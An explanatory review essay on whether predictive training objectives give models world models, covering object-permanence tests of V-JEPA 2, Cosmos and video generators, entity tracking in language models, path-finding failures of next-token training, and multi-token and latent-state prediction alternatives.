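V-JEPA 2, from Meta, has an encoder that turns the visible parts of a clip into vectors and a predictor that fills in the vectors for the hidden parts. The targets are the encoder's own vectors for those parts, so the model doesn't have to reproduce every pixel. This removes some of the competition from visible detail. But the model fills gaps, often using frames both before and after them, rather than predicting the future. Its failures are therefore weaker evidence about next-token prediction than failures by Cosmos.

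### Two worlds that differ only where the model cannot see

Xie and Alanwar rendered pairs of short scenes in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed, sometimes with rectangles moving above it. At a chosen frame, the ball vanishes in one scene and keeps moving in the other. The two scenes are identical up to that frame, and afterwards they differ only inside the strip where the ball travels.

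The researchers withheld the strip from V-JEPA 2 from that frame on, so the model's input was the same in both worlds. They had its predictor fill in the missing vectors, then ran the encoder on each complete world and checked which world's vectors were closer to the prediction at the ball's expected position. The score is the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the world with the ball. They calculated a score for every two frames (0.27 seconds).

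Guessing would score 0.5, but a model that filled the gap with background would score close to 0, so the researchers repeated the test without ever drawing a ball. They also scored a copy of the encoder's last view of the same place, which shows how a model would do if it left the picture unchanged. The table shows the results for ViT-H, the middle of three model sizes, grouped by time since the ball was last visible.

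| | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball: V-JEPA 2 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball: never drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball: last view copied | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Stationary ball: V-JEPA 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Stationary ball: never drawn | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Stationary ball: last view copied | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

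The model lost the moving ball within 0.27 seconds and kept the stationary one only some of the time. In both cases, it did worse than a frozen picture for most of the period. The smaller and larger versions lost the moving ball at about the same speed.

These scores overstate how completely the ball disappeared from the prediction. V-JEPA 2 outputs a single set of features, not probabilities, and its training rewards it for being close to the typical answer. If it treated the ball as slightly more likely to be gone than present, its output would move towards the background and the score could fall to zero. Xie and Alanwar therefore also measured where the prediction lay on a line from 0 (the world without the ball) to 1 (the world with it). After 0.53 seconds, the prediction for the moving ball was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 when no ball had been drawn and 0.87 for the copied view. The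 prediction still contained a slowly fading trace of the ball, but the trace was too weak to bring it closer to the world with the ball than to the world without it.

In a harder version, a visible box closed over the ball and carried it along. When the box opened after 0.53 seconds, the prediction matched the world with the ball in only 5% of scenes, and when it opened after two seconds, in none. The encoder's vectors for the box still contained information about whether the ball was inside. In clips where the box stayed closed, a linear probe recovered this information with 91% to 100% accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. But when the researchers fitted a probe to the encoder's representation of the opened box and applied it to the predictor's output, the probe detected the ball in 2% of scenes at 0.53 seconds and in none later.

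The encoder had connected the ball to a moving box, but the predictor made almost no use of that connection. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, including those from before the box closed, so the probe doesn't show that it could carry the ball's location forward from one clip to the next.

### A model that does predict the next token

VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, kept even less information about hidden objects than V-JEPA 2. Its large version reconstructed the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds after it was hidden, and its base versions didn't reconstruct the hidden ball at all.

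Cosmos-Predict1-4B provides the most direct test of the argument because it predicts each token from earlier ones. Xie and Alanwar hid a ball in a visible box, then compared the log-probabilities the model gave to two versions of the box opening, one with the ball inside and one without. Tokens that depict a ball are harder to predict than tokens that depict an empty box, so the raw comparison favours the empty box. They corrected for this by subtracting the same difference measured in a control scene. In one control the box had never held a ball, and in the other a ball rolled out of the picture as the box closed.

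The table gives the corrected averages in nats. A positive number means the model assigned a higher probability to the ball being in the box than it did in the control.

| Box | Time hidden | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
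| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

The second control rules out the conclusion, which the first alone would suggest, that Cosmos tracks a ball carried inside a box. When a ball appears earlier in the scene, the model becomes more likely to predict one later, and it predicts one in the moving box at least as strongly when the ball has rolled away somewhere else. The model connects the ball with its hiding place only when the box is stationary.

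A model that copies from earlier frames would probably produce this pattern. Copying is enough when the box hasn't moved, because earlier frames show the ball exactly where the box opens. If the box has moved, the model has to combine where the ball went in with how the box travelled. Xie and Alanwar didn't test this explanation, and they can't explain why the last figure is so clearly negative. They also ran Cosmos below its training resolution, on 30 scenes per condition. Even so, next-token training on a great deal of video evidently did not make this model treat a carried object as moving with its container.

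Transformers can learn to track hidden objects when researchers train them for it. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a model that carries an internal state through a video to answer questions about which cup hides an object. Earlier systems for this game wrote out the cup's path as text or called a separate tracking program.

### Masks, containers and benchmark scores

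V-JEPA 2's ability to keep track of a hidden ball depends partly on how much of the rest of the picture is visible. In its original training, masks hid the same blocks in every frame, covering about 90% of the picture. The main ball test hid only a strip, and only from a certain moment. Xie and Alanwar also tried hiding a block in every frame, along with 90% of the remaining picture, except for the ball's approach. ViT-H then kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, with scores between 0.87 and 1.00, but the other two model sizes still lost it almost at once.

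One possible reason is that the predictor normally fills a gap from its immediate surroundings and uses earlier frames only when it has little other information. Consistent with this, when the researchers showed the model the ball again in the last four frames, its prediction changed only in the slot right next to those frames, where the score rose from 0.00 to 0.15. A model that represented the ball as one continuing object should have filled in the whole gap.

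Further training changed which hidden objects the model kept. After 16,000 more steps on natural video with blocks hidden in every frame, ViT-L kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost a stationary one most of the time. When the training mixture also included masks that covered a region only from some moment onwards, and a few synthetic containers, it kept a stationary ball to the end of the test. But after 0.8 seconds, it placed a moving ball where it had last been visible, rather than further along its path, in 82% of scenes. This is a sensible thing to learn from such masks, because most things that go out of view in everyday footage probably stay where they are.

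The predictor learned about containers quickly. Xie and Alanwar kept the encoder fixed and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The score for a ball in a box rose from at most 0.17 to 1.00 for every hiding time up to 2.93 seconds, while the scores for boxes that shouldn't contain a ball stayed at 0.02 or below. Over natural video backgrounds, the score for a ball in a box was between 0.85 and 0.97.

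The training scenes came from the same program as the test scenes, so a perfect score isn't surprising. The model also seems to have learned a strong tendency to predict that hidden objects persist, more than an ability to revise that prediction. In the earlier test with a gap in the middle, it kept predicting a hidden ball for 1.6 seconds even when the final frames showed that the ball was gone. In a similar experiment with coins in real hands, a retrained predictor learned the shortcut of predicting a coin in any closed hand that had held one earlier, even if the coin had been removed before the hand closed. The researchers eliminated the shortcut by including such cases in training and by training the encoder too.

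They then checked whether a standard benchmark would have detected any of this. IntPhys-2019 uses pairs of possible and impossible videos, and a model passes if it predicts the impossible one less accurately. The original ViT-H scored 84.2%, even though it loses track of a moving ball in about a quarter of a second. Training on containers raised its score to 93.3%, which looks like evidence that the model had learned object permanence.

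But training on the same kind of scenes without the container masks raised the score to 94.3%, even though the resulting models couldn't keep a ball in a closed box. Training on scenes where nothing moved gave 93.8%, and even training on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in each frame gave 88.7%. About half of the improvement therefore seems to come from getting used to rendered scenes. The ranking of these training methods also changed under another common scoring rule. A good IntPhys score is thus weak evidence that a model represents hidden objects, at least for the models in this study.

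All the ball scores come from scenes of simple shapes made with one rendering program, and nobody has run the two-world test on real footage of objects passing behind other objects. V-JEPA 2's failure might be less severe on real footage. The comparison between encoder and predictor is harder to dismiss, because both received the same scenes.

### Video generators asked to continue a scene

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 video generators with a benchmark called WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence). Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a clip. A diffusion model that produces all the frames of a clip together doesn't have to determine the hidden part of a scene before it generates the object's reappearance. Its success would show that it can make a clip consistent, but not that it maintains a state over time.

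The benchmark has 300 questions in six families:

- A moving object passes behind a screen or through a tunnel.
- A moving screen covers objects that stay where they are.
- A container hides an object and may then move, turn or swap places with another.
- An object meets a barrier whose hole may be too small for it.
- The support under an object slides away.
- A moving object hits others.

The first three families test permanence and the last three test solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through one another. In most questions, the model gets a written prompt and the first two and a half seconds of an animation, and has to produce the rest. Twenty people compared pairs of results without knowing which models had made them. They judged agreement with the prompt, natural motion, and whether objects persisted, all together. The researchers converted 361 of these comparisons into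 Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, with an average of 1,500.

Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first place at 1,724. PWM-WROP, which the researchers trained on 1.5 million similar animations, came third at 1,680, and Seedance 2.5 was fourth at 1,650. The next model was more than 100 points lower. How a model uses the opening clip seemed to matter more than the model's size. Wan, MiniMax and Seedance use the clip as a reference and generate the whole event afresh. Other models have to continue from its last frame, and some repaint the clip frame by frame, which makes it hard to show anything that happens later.

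Some failures are easy to recognise as failures of permanence. In one question, three balls roll into tunnels, and Gemini Omni Flash showed four coming out. In another, three cups sit on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable makes half a turn. Seedance animated the turn correctly but revealed the ball under the cup that was now at the front. One would expect this mistake from a model that keeps track of the ball's original position but doesn't update it when the cup moves. In questions about barriers, the most common failure was a ball passing through a hole half its width.

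PWM-WROP got all three of these cases right. It was the best of the four models that continue directly from the opening clip. It finished about 220 Elo points ahead of the next one, which implies that raters would prefer it about 78% of the time. Its rank ranged from first, when a screen covered stationary objects, to eighth, on collisions.

Targeted training probably explains some of this lead, but the study doesn't show how much. Zhang and colleagues point out that the models also differ in architecture. The comparison didn't include Cosmos3-Nano, the model that PWM-WROP started from before the extra training. The training animations also came from the same 150 programs as the exam questions, so a high rating may partly reflect familiarity with those situations. Elo ratings only compare models with one another, so they don't measure how often even the best one gets the answer right.

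Other benchmarks give absolute scores for a harder task, continuing an event while it is out of view. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, asked models to show a process such as a match burning or water filling a glass, then to block the view for a while. In a comparison using Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process moved forward in 85% of videos with an unbroken view, but in only 17% when something interrupted the view. Each model produced a hidden change that was also physically plausible and consistent in at most 10% of cases. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, found the same tendency in 23 generators. When the camera turned away and came back, objects were usually in the same state as before. Increasing the size of one model from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score from 0.66 to 0.62.

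These results resemble those from the retrained V-JEPA 2, which tended to leave a moving ball where it was last seen. But they are less certain than the numbers make them look, because both benchmarks use AI models as judges. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a judge rates whether a reappearance looks natural and can't verify where the object went while out of view. A generator could therefore pass by inventing a plausible outcome, or fail because its correct outcome looked odd.

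### Objects that the text stops mentioning

The case of the carried ball also arises in text. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the garden, the football is in the garden too, although the sentence about the garden doesn't mention it. This fact doesn't help a language model predict the text until someone in the story looks for the football.

Language models handle an easier version well. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between containers. They checked whether a model gave a continuation with the right location a higher probability than one with a wrong location. People chose correctly 79% of the time on a similar task. Pythia reached human level with 410 million parameters and scored 89.6% with 12 billion,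 while two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters were right almost every time. Invented object names made little difference, so the models weren't relying on where objects usually belong.

The Pythia models had no training beyond next-token prediction, so this is good evidence that the objective can teach a model to use an object's location later. But the stories named each object every time it moved, so a model could succeed by finding the last sentence that mentioned the key and copying the container from it.

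In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something similar on a stricter task. They gave models a list of what was in seven boxes, then instructions to put, remove or move objects, and then the words "Box 1 contains the". If a model kept a running record of all the boxes, its hidden state at the end should contain the location of every object. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of any object mentioned in the text were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box named at the end were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model seems to have gathered a box's contents when the prompt named it, rather than keeping track of all the boxes.

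The way the models handled removal supports this. They marked a removed object as something not to mention, without tying the mark to a particular box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that if the hat was in Box 3, an instruction to remove it from Box 0 would still make the models omit the hat when describing Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made such errors 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49% of the time. When an object was removed and then put back, CodeLlama made errors in 62% of cases and Llama in 1%. A model can therefore answer most ordinary questions about the boxes without a coherent record of them, much as the models trained on Manhattan routes could give legal directions without a coherent map.

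Working out the answer at the end gets harder as more steps affect it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested the newer Gemma-4-26B on objects that swapped places, requiring an immediate answer. The model tracked one swap perfectly and two swaps 88% to 94% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 75% for three or four. From three swaps on, it usually misplaced even an object that no swap had moved. It could still report the last swap correctly every time, so it had access to the text but failed to combine the steps.

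None of these tasks involves an object that moves without being mentioned. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, studied this case with simple stories about four people carrying three objects between six rooms. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state at the end of each sentence found the objects' locations only 42% of the time. The best of the more complex decoders that Liu trained directly on object locations reached 78%. Accuracy rose to 98% with a decoder that identified where each person was and who held each object, then applied the rule that a held object moves with its holder.

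The decoder was following the story by itself, so the 98% doesn't prove that the language model tracks the football. As a control, Liu replaced the hidden states with the model's initial vectors for the words of the current sentence, which contain nothing from earlier in the story, and the same decoder still reached 98.5%. The 42% is a better guide to how much a single hidden state contains in a simple, readable form, and it gives little support to the idea that the model updates the football's location as Mary walks.

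Researchers could test this more directly by replacing the hidden states from the sentence in which Mary walks into the garden with those from a story in which she walks there carrying nothing. If the model then gave a different answer about the football, it must have stored something about the football during a sentence that didn't mention it.

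## What changes when models are trained to predict further ahead

In the path-finding task from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, next-token training rewards models for looking ahead, but they don't learn to do it. A small graph shows why.

Suppose two paths lead out from node 7. One runs 7, 3, 9, 4 and the other runs 7, 5, 2, 8. The text lists the six connections in random order, always with the node nearer the centre first:

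2–8, 7–3, 9–4, 5–2, 7–5, 3–9

It then gives the centre (7) and the goal (8), and the model has to write the path 7, 5, 2, 8.

Because of teacher forcing, the model can predict 2 by finding the connection that starts with 5 and copying its other end. It can get from 2 to 8 the same way.

That leaves the 5 to predict. Two connections start with 7, so the model has to work backwards from the goal, 8. The connection that ends in 8 gives 2, and the connection that ends in 2 gives 5. If the model gets only one of these lookups right, it ends up at an arbitrary node and does no better than guessing, so the loss doesn't fall until both are right. If there are ten possible operations for each lookup, there are 100 combinations to search on this graph and 10,000 on a graph that needs four lookups.

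The model could have learned the procedure one lookup at a time from the later nodes. Predicting 2 from only the graph and the goal takes a single backward lookup, and a model that had learned this would need just one more to reach 5. But once the model learns the copying shortcut, its loss on the later nodes is close to zero, so they provide almost no training signal for learning the lookups.

The researchers trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large got the whole path right. Path lengths include the centre.

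| Graph | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model did about as well as picking a path at random. When the researchers started it on a random path, it followed that path to the end at least 95% of the time on all but the largest graph. They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, and it did no better than chance. So the first step is hard to learn on its own, and the shortcut hurts performance because it keeps the other steps from helping the model learn the first one.

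Teacherless training replaces the revealed part of the path with dummy symbols, so the model has to predict every node from the graph and the goal. The model first became accurate on the nodes nearest the goal, which fits the idea that it learned one backward lookup at a time. But a smaller transformer succeeded only on the simplest graph, and Mamba, a different type of network, failed on every graph. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method worked inconsistently, but cites the successes as further evidence that teacher forcing is the problem.

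*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removes the shortcut by making the graph branch at every node along the way, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Models trained on next-token prediction then began to learn the task, and accuracy rose with the amount of data and the size of the model. This may be because the choices near the goal are easier versions of the first choice, so the model gets some reward for learning each piece.

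The original failure therefore seems to need an unusual combination, in which one token requires several steps of foresight and nothing else in the text rewards learning those steps. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* conjectures, without testing it, that stories have this problem too, because a writer must plan a plot twist before the events that set it up. Pretrained models do sometimes store a coming rhyme in verse, where the words leading up to the rhyme probably provide some of the partial credit that the graph lacks.

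### Why this differs from compounding errors

Another common criticism of next-token prediction, made by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others, is that small errors add up as a model generates text. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%.

This argument assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well, but the path-finding models never learned to predict the first step. Given that step, a small transformer nearly always completed the path, even when paths were 40 nodes long. The two problems also have different remedies. If a model has a good plan but makes occasional mistakes, a program that checks the output and backtracks could correct them. On a star graph, such a program could try every path in turn, but then the program rather than the model would be doing the search.

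The 87% figure also applies only when there is exactly one right answer. Most passages can continue in many acceptable ways, so a single unexpected word doesn't necessarily ruin them.

### What the alternatives reward

Several research groups have added training targets further ahead in the text. They usually keep the next-token loss and, after training, discard the parts of the model added to predict the extra targets, so the finished model generates text as usual. The extra targets wouldn't change a perfect predictor's next-token probabilities, so any benefit has to come from what an imperfect model learns or how quickly it learns.

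In multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024, one transformer feeds k output heads. Each head predicts a token at a different distance without seeing the tokens in between. In Huang and colleagues' notation, roughly, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), with m running from 1 to k

In the simplified transcript described earlier, a cue makes no difference for four words and then switches the text to advertising words. In next-token training, the cue first lowers the loss when the model predicts word 5 from the state at word 4. With five heads, the model also has to predict word 5 from the state at the cue, so representing the coming break there immediately lowers the loss by 1 bit. A computation that would have been pre-caching now helps with one of that position's own predictions. But with four heads, training rewards knowledge of a break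 120 words away only three words earlier than next-token training does.

On the small graph, a second head at the centre must predict 2, which takes one backward lookup instead of two. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified two-layer transformer can learn a three-node path in this backward order. The extra head gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches it to attend to the goal, and the second layer then learns to find the connection leading to that goal. Huang and colleagues also saw a similar attention pattern in an ordinary eight-layer model. In their experiments with two paths of five nodes, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training examples.

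Predicting an extra token helps less on longer paths, where the second node is still many lookups from the goal. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, found that even with four extra heads, small transformers couldn't solve graphs with two paths of length eight. They proposed training the model to predict a summary of future tokens instead. One version of the summary lists the tokens that appear in a coming window, in any order. With this kind of target, their models solved the path-finding task perfectly. A window of 100 tokens would probably cover a break 40 or 50 words after its cue, but not one 120 words after it.

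A list like this treats every upcoming word as equally worth predicting. In their other version, Mahajan and colleagues first train a second language model that reads text from right to left. They then train the main model to match the second model's hidden state. This state summarises the rest of the text and should emphasise whatever helps to predict the current token.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trains the model to predict its own next hidden state. A small network receives the current top hidden state and the true next token, and predicts the next top hidden state. This rules out the transformer that predicts ACA and BCB perfectly with the same top state after "A" as after "B". The small network would receive that same state and the token C in both cases, but would have to produce two different states. It can do this only if the transformer keeps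 the first letter in its top state.

Training a model only to predict its next hidden state could fail, because if every hidden state were identical, the next one would be perfectly predictable but carry no information about the text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that a model with ideal token predictions can still make errors when it runs forward through its own hidden states.

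Predicting forward one state at a time also lets errors build up. In *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) add a coarser level of prediction to reduce these errors. They summarise the last few hidden states in one vector and train the model to predict the summary several steps ahead, without giving it the tokens in between. Adding this level left predictions about as accurate over short distances and made them more accurate over longer ones, up to the eight steps tested.

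In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) change generation as well as training. At chosen positions, their model feeds its hidden state back into itself several times before it produces a token. Training rewards each of these extra states for predicting one of the next few tokens, and the states can all influence one another. For example, the first blank in a Sudoku row might allow either 1 or 3. If a later blank in the row allows only 3, the first must be 1, and the extra steps give the model a chance to work this out before it fills the first blank.

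### Comparisons with next-token training

Mahajan and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, training 8-billion-parameter models on the same trillion tokens. The multi-token models predicted one extra token, either in the standard way or with a design from DeepSeek. In the maths and code scores, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

| Test | Next token | Multi-token | DeepSeek multi-token | Learned summary |
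|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 61.7% | 76.6% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 53.1% | 55.2% | 42.6% | 55.9% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 70.5% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 33.5% | 35.1% |
| Basic Python (MBPP) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Python functions (HumanEval+) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

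The learned summary did better than plain next-token training on five of the six tests, but its lead on MATH was within the margin of error. Using the summary also roughly doubled the compute needed for training, because the right-to-left model was as large as the main one. At 3 billion parameters, the summary's lead over next-token training disappeared on MATH and was very small on code, while DeepSeek's design did better on most tests.

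Predicting further ahead didn't always improve scores. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to predict a list of words from the next 100 tokens, it scored 71.4% on grade-school maths, above standard multi-token prediction, but only 66.2% on the easier science questions. Predicting a randomly chosen token from the next 32 lowered both scores, to 59.8% and 56.4%.

Shi and colleagues compared 1-billion-parameter models on writing Python functions. The model trained with next-token prediction solved 8.8% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 9.2% for multi-token prediction, 10.6% for next-state prediction and 11.3% for their own two-level method. One would expect this order if richer targets help, but the difference between the top two methods is about one of the benchmark's 164 problems.

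The gains are clearer on puzzles where an early choice can rule out the solution. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and in 3-SAT, a solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Huang and colleagues found that predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on Countdown and from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT.

Noci and colleagues raised accuracy on full Sudokus from 12.5% to 35.5% by training a model to look ahead. A model with the same number of extra "pause" tokens but no such training stayed at 12.5%. On four-by-four Sudokus, the pause tokens alone provided about half the gain. On mazes, the total gain was only 3 percentage points.

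### The cost of anticipation

Multi-token prediction often makes small models worse at ordinary language. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) cites Gloeckle and colleagues' finding that this happens below about 3 billion parameters, and measures the effect in models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion. The paper also tests its own method, which needs less computation and trains a small network to predict the model's middle-layer states up to several tokens ahead. The network isn't given the tokens in between, as it would be in next-state prediction.

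| Training target | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Average over 22 language tasks | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.751 | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| Multi-token, standard | 0.776 | 39.3% | 51.4% |
| Multi-token, simpler heads | 0.764 | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| Multi-token, DeepSeek design | 0.817 | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| Learned summary | 0.753 | 40.3% | 34.9% |
| LightMTP, state four tokens ahead | 0.752 | 40.1% | 55.5% |
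| LightMTP, all four states | 0.751 | 40.3% | 54.0% |

The multi-token models in the table predict four tokens ahead. Every added target improved performance on the Countdown puzzle except the learned summary, whose training became unstable. Most of the models trained to look ahead also made better early choices, in that the target number was more often still reachable after each equation they wrote. Yet none of the methods in the table predicted ordinary text better than plain next-token training. The two standard multi-token versions and DeepSeek's design did worse, even though they were trained on 12% to 21% more text.

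Czinczoll and colleagues then trained linear probes to read upcoming tokens from each model's top hidden state. They define anticipation cost as

anticipation cost = increase in next-token loss / gain in accuracy on later tokens

with both changes measured against the model trained only on the next token. Four versions of LightMTP had the lowest costs. The costs for the learned summary and DeepSeek's design were about a hundred times as high as the lowest. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed the hidden states at different positions apart, later tokens became easier to read, but the next-token loss rose. They conclude that at this scale, making later tokens more readable eventually harms next-token prediction.

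The harm to next-token prediction, however, depends on which layer the probe reads. The top hidden state normally feeds only the current prediction, so forcing information about later tokens into it takes up space that a standard transformer could use to predict the next token. Keeping the same information in lower layers might interfere less, since later positions can attend to it there.

The design from Monea and colleagues that separates memory from prediction is also relevant to this drawback. At 1.68 billion parameters, a standard transformer needed 2.6 times as much text to reach the same loss as the separated model, whose training steps take up to twice as long. Extra memory doesn't explain the advantage, because a version that kept all its prediction states available to later positions had about twice as much memory and still did worse at every size.

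If the two roles compete for the same hidden states, some of the conflict that Czinczoll and colleagues measured comes from the architecture. Adding targets further ahead to a model with separate states for each role would test this, because the conflict should be smaller in that model.

### Different pasts with the same future

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that multi-token prediction makes a model's hidden states more similar for histories that lead to the same later token. This helps when the histories have reached the same situation, but it can also make different situations harder for the model to tell apart. Training a model to predict further ahead therefore doesn't necessarily give it a better representation of its world.

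Training a model to predict two steps ahead can make it learn connections that are absent from its training data. One demonstration uses two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A simple model that predicts one step ahead learns only the connections in those routes. A two-step version predicts the next place, then uses that prediction to predict the place after it. Once it has learned that D leads to E, strengthening a connection from A to D helps it predict that A leads to E in two steps, so training strengthens that connection even though neither route contains it.

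In transformers trained on routes through random graphs, predicting four tokens instead of one increased the similarity of hidden states with the same goal and the same next position from 0.29 to 0.44. But it also increased the similarity of states with the same goal and different next positions, from 0.11 to 0.30. On street networks, the similarity of states with the same goal and different next positions increased only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.12.

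Zhong and colleagues' remedy ties each longer prediction to the hidden state and token that the model actually reaches. They report fewer illegal shortcuts and better handling of disturbances on Manhattan taxi routes. Similarly, a model rewarded for predicting where a hidden ball reappears could predict correctly without representing a path the ball could have taken.

### Predicting states instead of observations

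LeCun proposed a larger change than adding targets to a language model. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) summarises his 2022 argument as a contrast between "word models" and "world models". On this view, a system that predicts tokens won't learn the structured states needed for planning. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes observations as vectors and predicts the vector of a future observation, given an action.

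*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that a model that has to reproduce every pixel uses capacity on texture and lighting that may be irrelevant to what happens next. If it predicts a learned vector instead, it can discard details that nothing in the context could predict. This is a serious argument for video, where a hidden ball may account for 1 bit among thousands of bits of visible detail. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) support it in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, where they found that predicting vectors held up better than predicting observations when the observations were unpredictable or the planning tasks were difficult. But V-JEPA 2 predicts vectors and still lost track of a moving ball almost as soon as it was hidden, so changing the target isn't enough to make a model keep track of hidden objects.

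*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) extends the argument to text by showing that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA in which each training pair is a passage and its continuation. These share a style and choice of words as well as a subject, whereas two independent captions of one scene share only the scene. A model trained to give the captions similar vectors therefore has to represent what they describe.

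The researchers measured how well text models agreed with DINOv2, an image model, about which items in a set were most alike. A model trained on pairs of captions scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while a model trained on next-token prediction with the same collection took 900 million samples to reach 0.111. After 900 million samples, a caption-trained model with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154.

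This is strong evidence that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to make text representations agree with image representations, but much weaker evidence about world models. A model that writes text needs to represent word choice, but it scores higher on this measure if it discards that information. Agreement about single scenes also doesn't test whether a model can follow a situation as it changes. Balestriero and LeCun note that their theory doesn't cover JEPAs that use a learned predictor as a world model, the design LeCun originally proposed.

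Dubois replies that language models and JEPAs lie on a continuum. He treats the text so far as a state and adding a token as an action, which makes every language model a limited world model. In this view, multi-token prediction, summaries of the future and next-state prediction are steps from language models towards JEPAs. The intermediate steps can all use ordinary text, and he estimates that about 10 trillion tokens of it exist. Only the last step needs records of observations and actions, of which perhaps a billion samples are available.

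The continuum helps organise the objectives, but the definition of a world model behind it is so broad that meeting it shows little about what a model represents. A program that chooses each word from only the previous one would also qualify as a world model, although it doesn't track anything. Dubois therefore needs evidence from hidden states, such as the Othello board, to show that language models represent more than the text. Not every JEPA needs records of actions, since Balestriero and LeCun trained theirs on captions.

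The continuum also has a sharper break than the one Dubois identifies, between methods that keep the next-token loss and those that drop it. Next-state prediction and LightMTP add a target in the space of hidden states to the next-token loss, so the model still has to predict every word. A pure JEPA drops that loss and can ignore whatever its encoder leaves out. This makes it more efficient when those details are irrelevant, but it may discard one that matters later, such as which cup a coin is under.

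### What a gain can prove

Next-token training can reward looking ahead even when an added target improves the model. In the path-finding task, looking ahead would have lowered the next-token loss, but the model did not learn to do it from next-token training alone.

In another of Mahajan and colleagues' tasks, next-token training succeeded but was slower. Each sequence contained groups of related items, with the item that linked each group coming last. Every method eventually produced consistent sequences. Predicting the learned summary took fewer training steps to reach this point, while predicting the list of coming words helped only when there were few groups. If the comparison had stopped early, next-token training might have seemed unable to teach the task.

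Training for longer can help tell these cases apart. On the star graphs, the researchers trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data without success, and Hu and colleagues' eight million examples didn't help either. For practical purposes, next-token training gave those models no usable signal. On the branching version, more data helped, so the signal was usable, though weak or slow to learn from.

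A gain can also have other causes. Noci and colleagues' model does more computation before each difficult token, and the learned summary relies on a second model. Czinczoll and colleagues found that models trained to predict further ahead made fewer errors in the syntax and naming of code, but this may reflect better attention to the next few tokens rather than to text further ahead. Monea and colleagues got a large improvement without changing the training objective.

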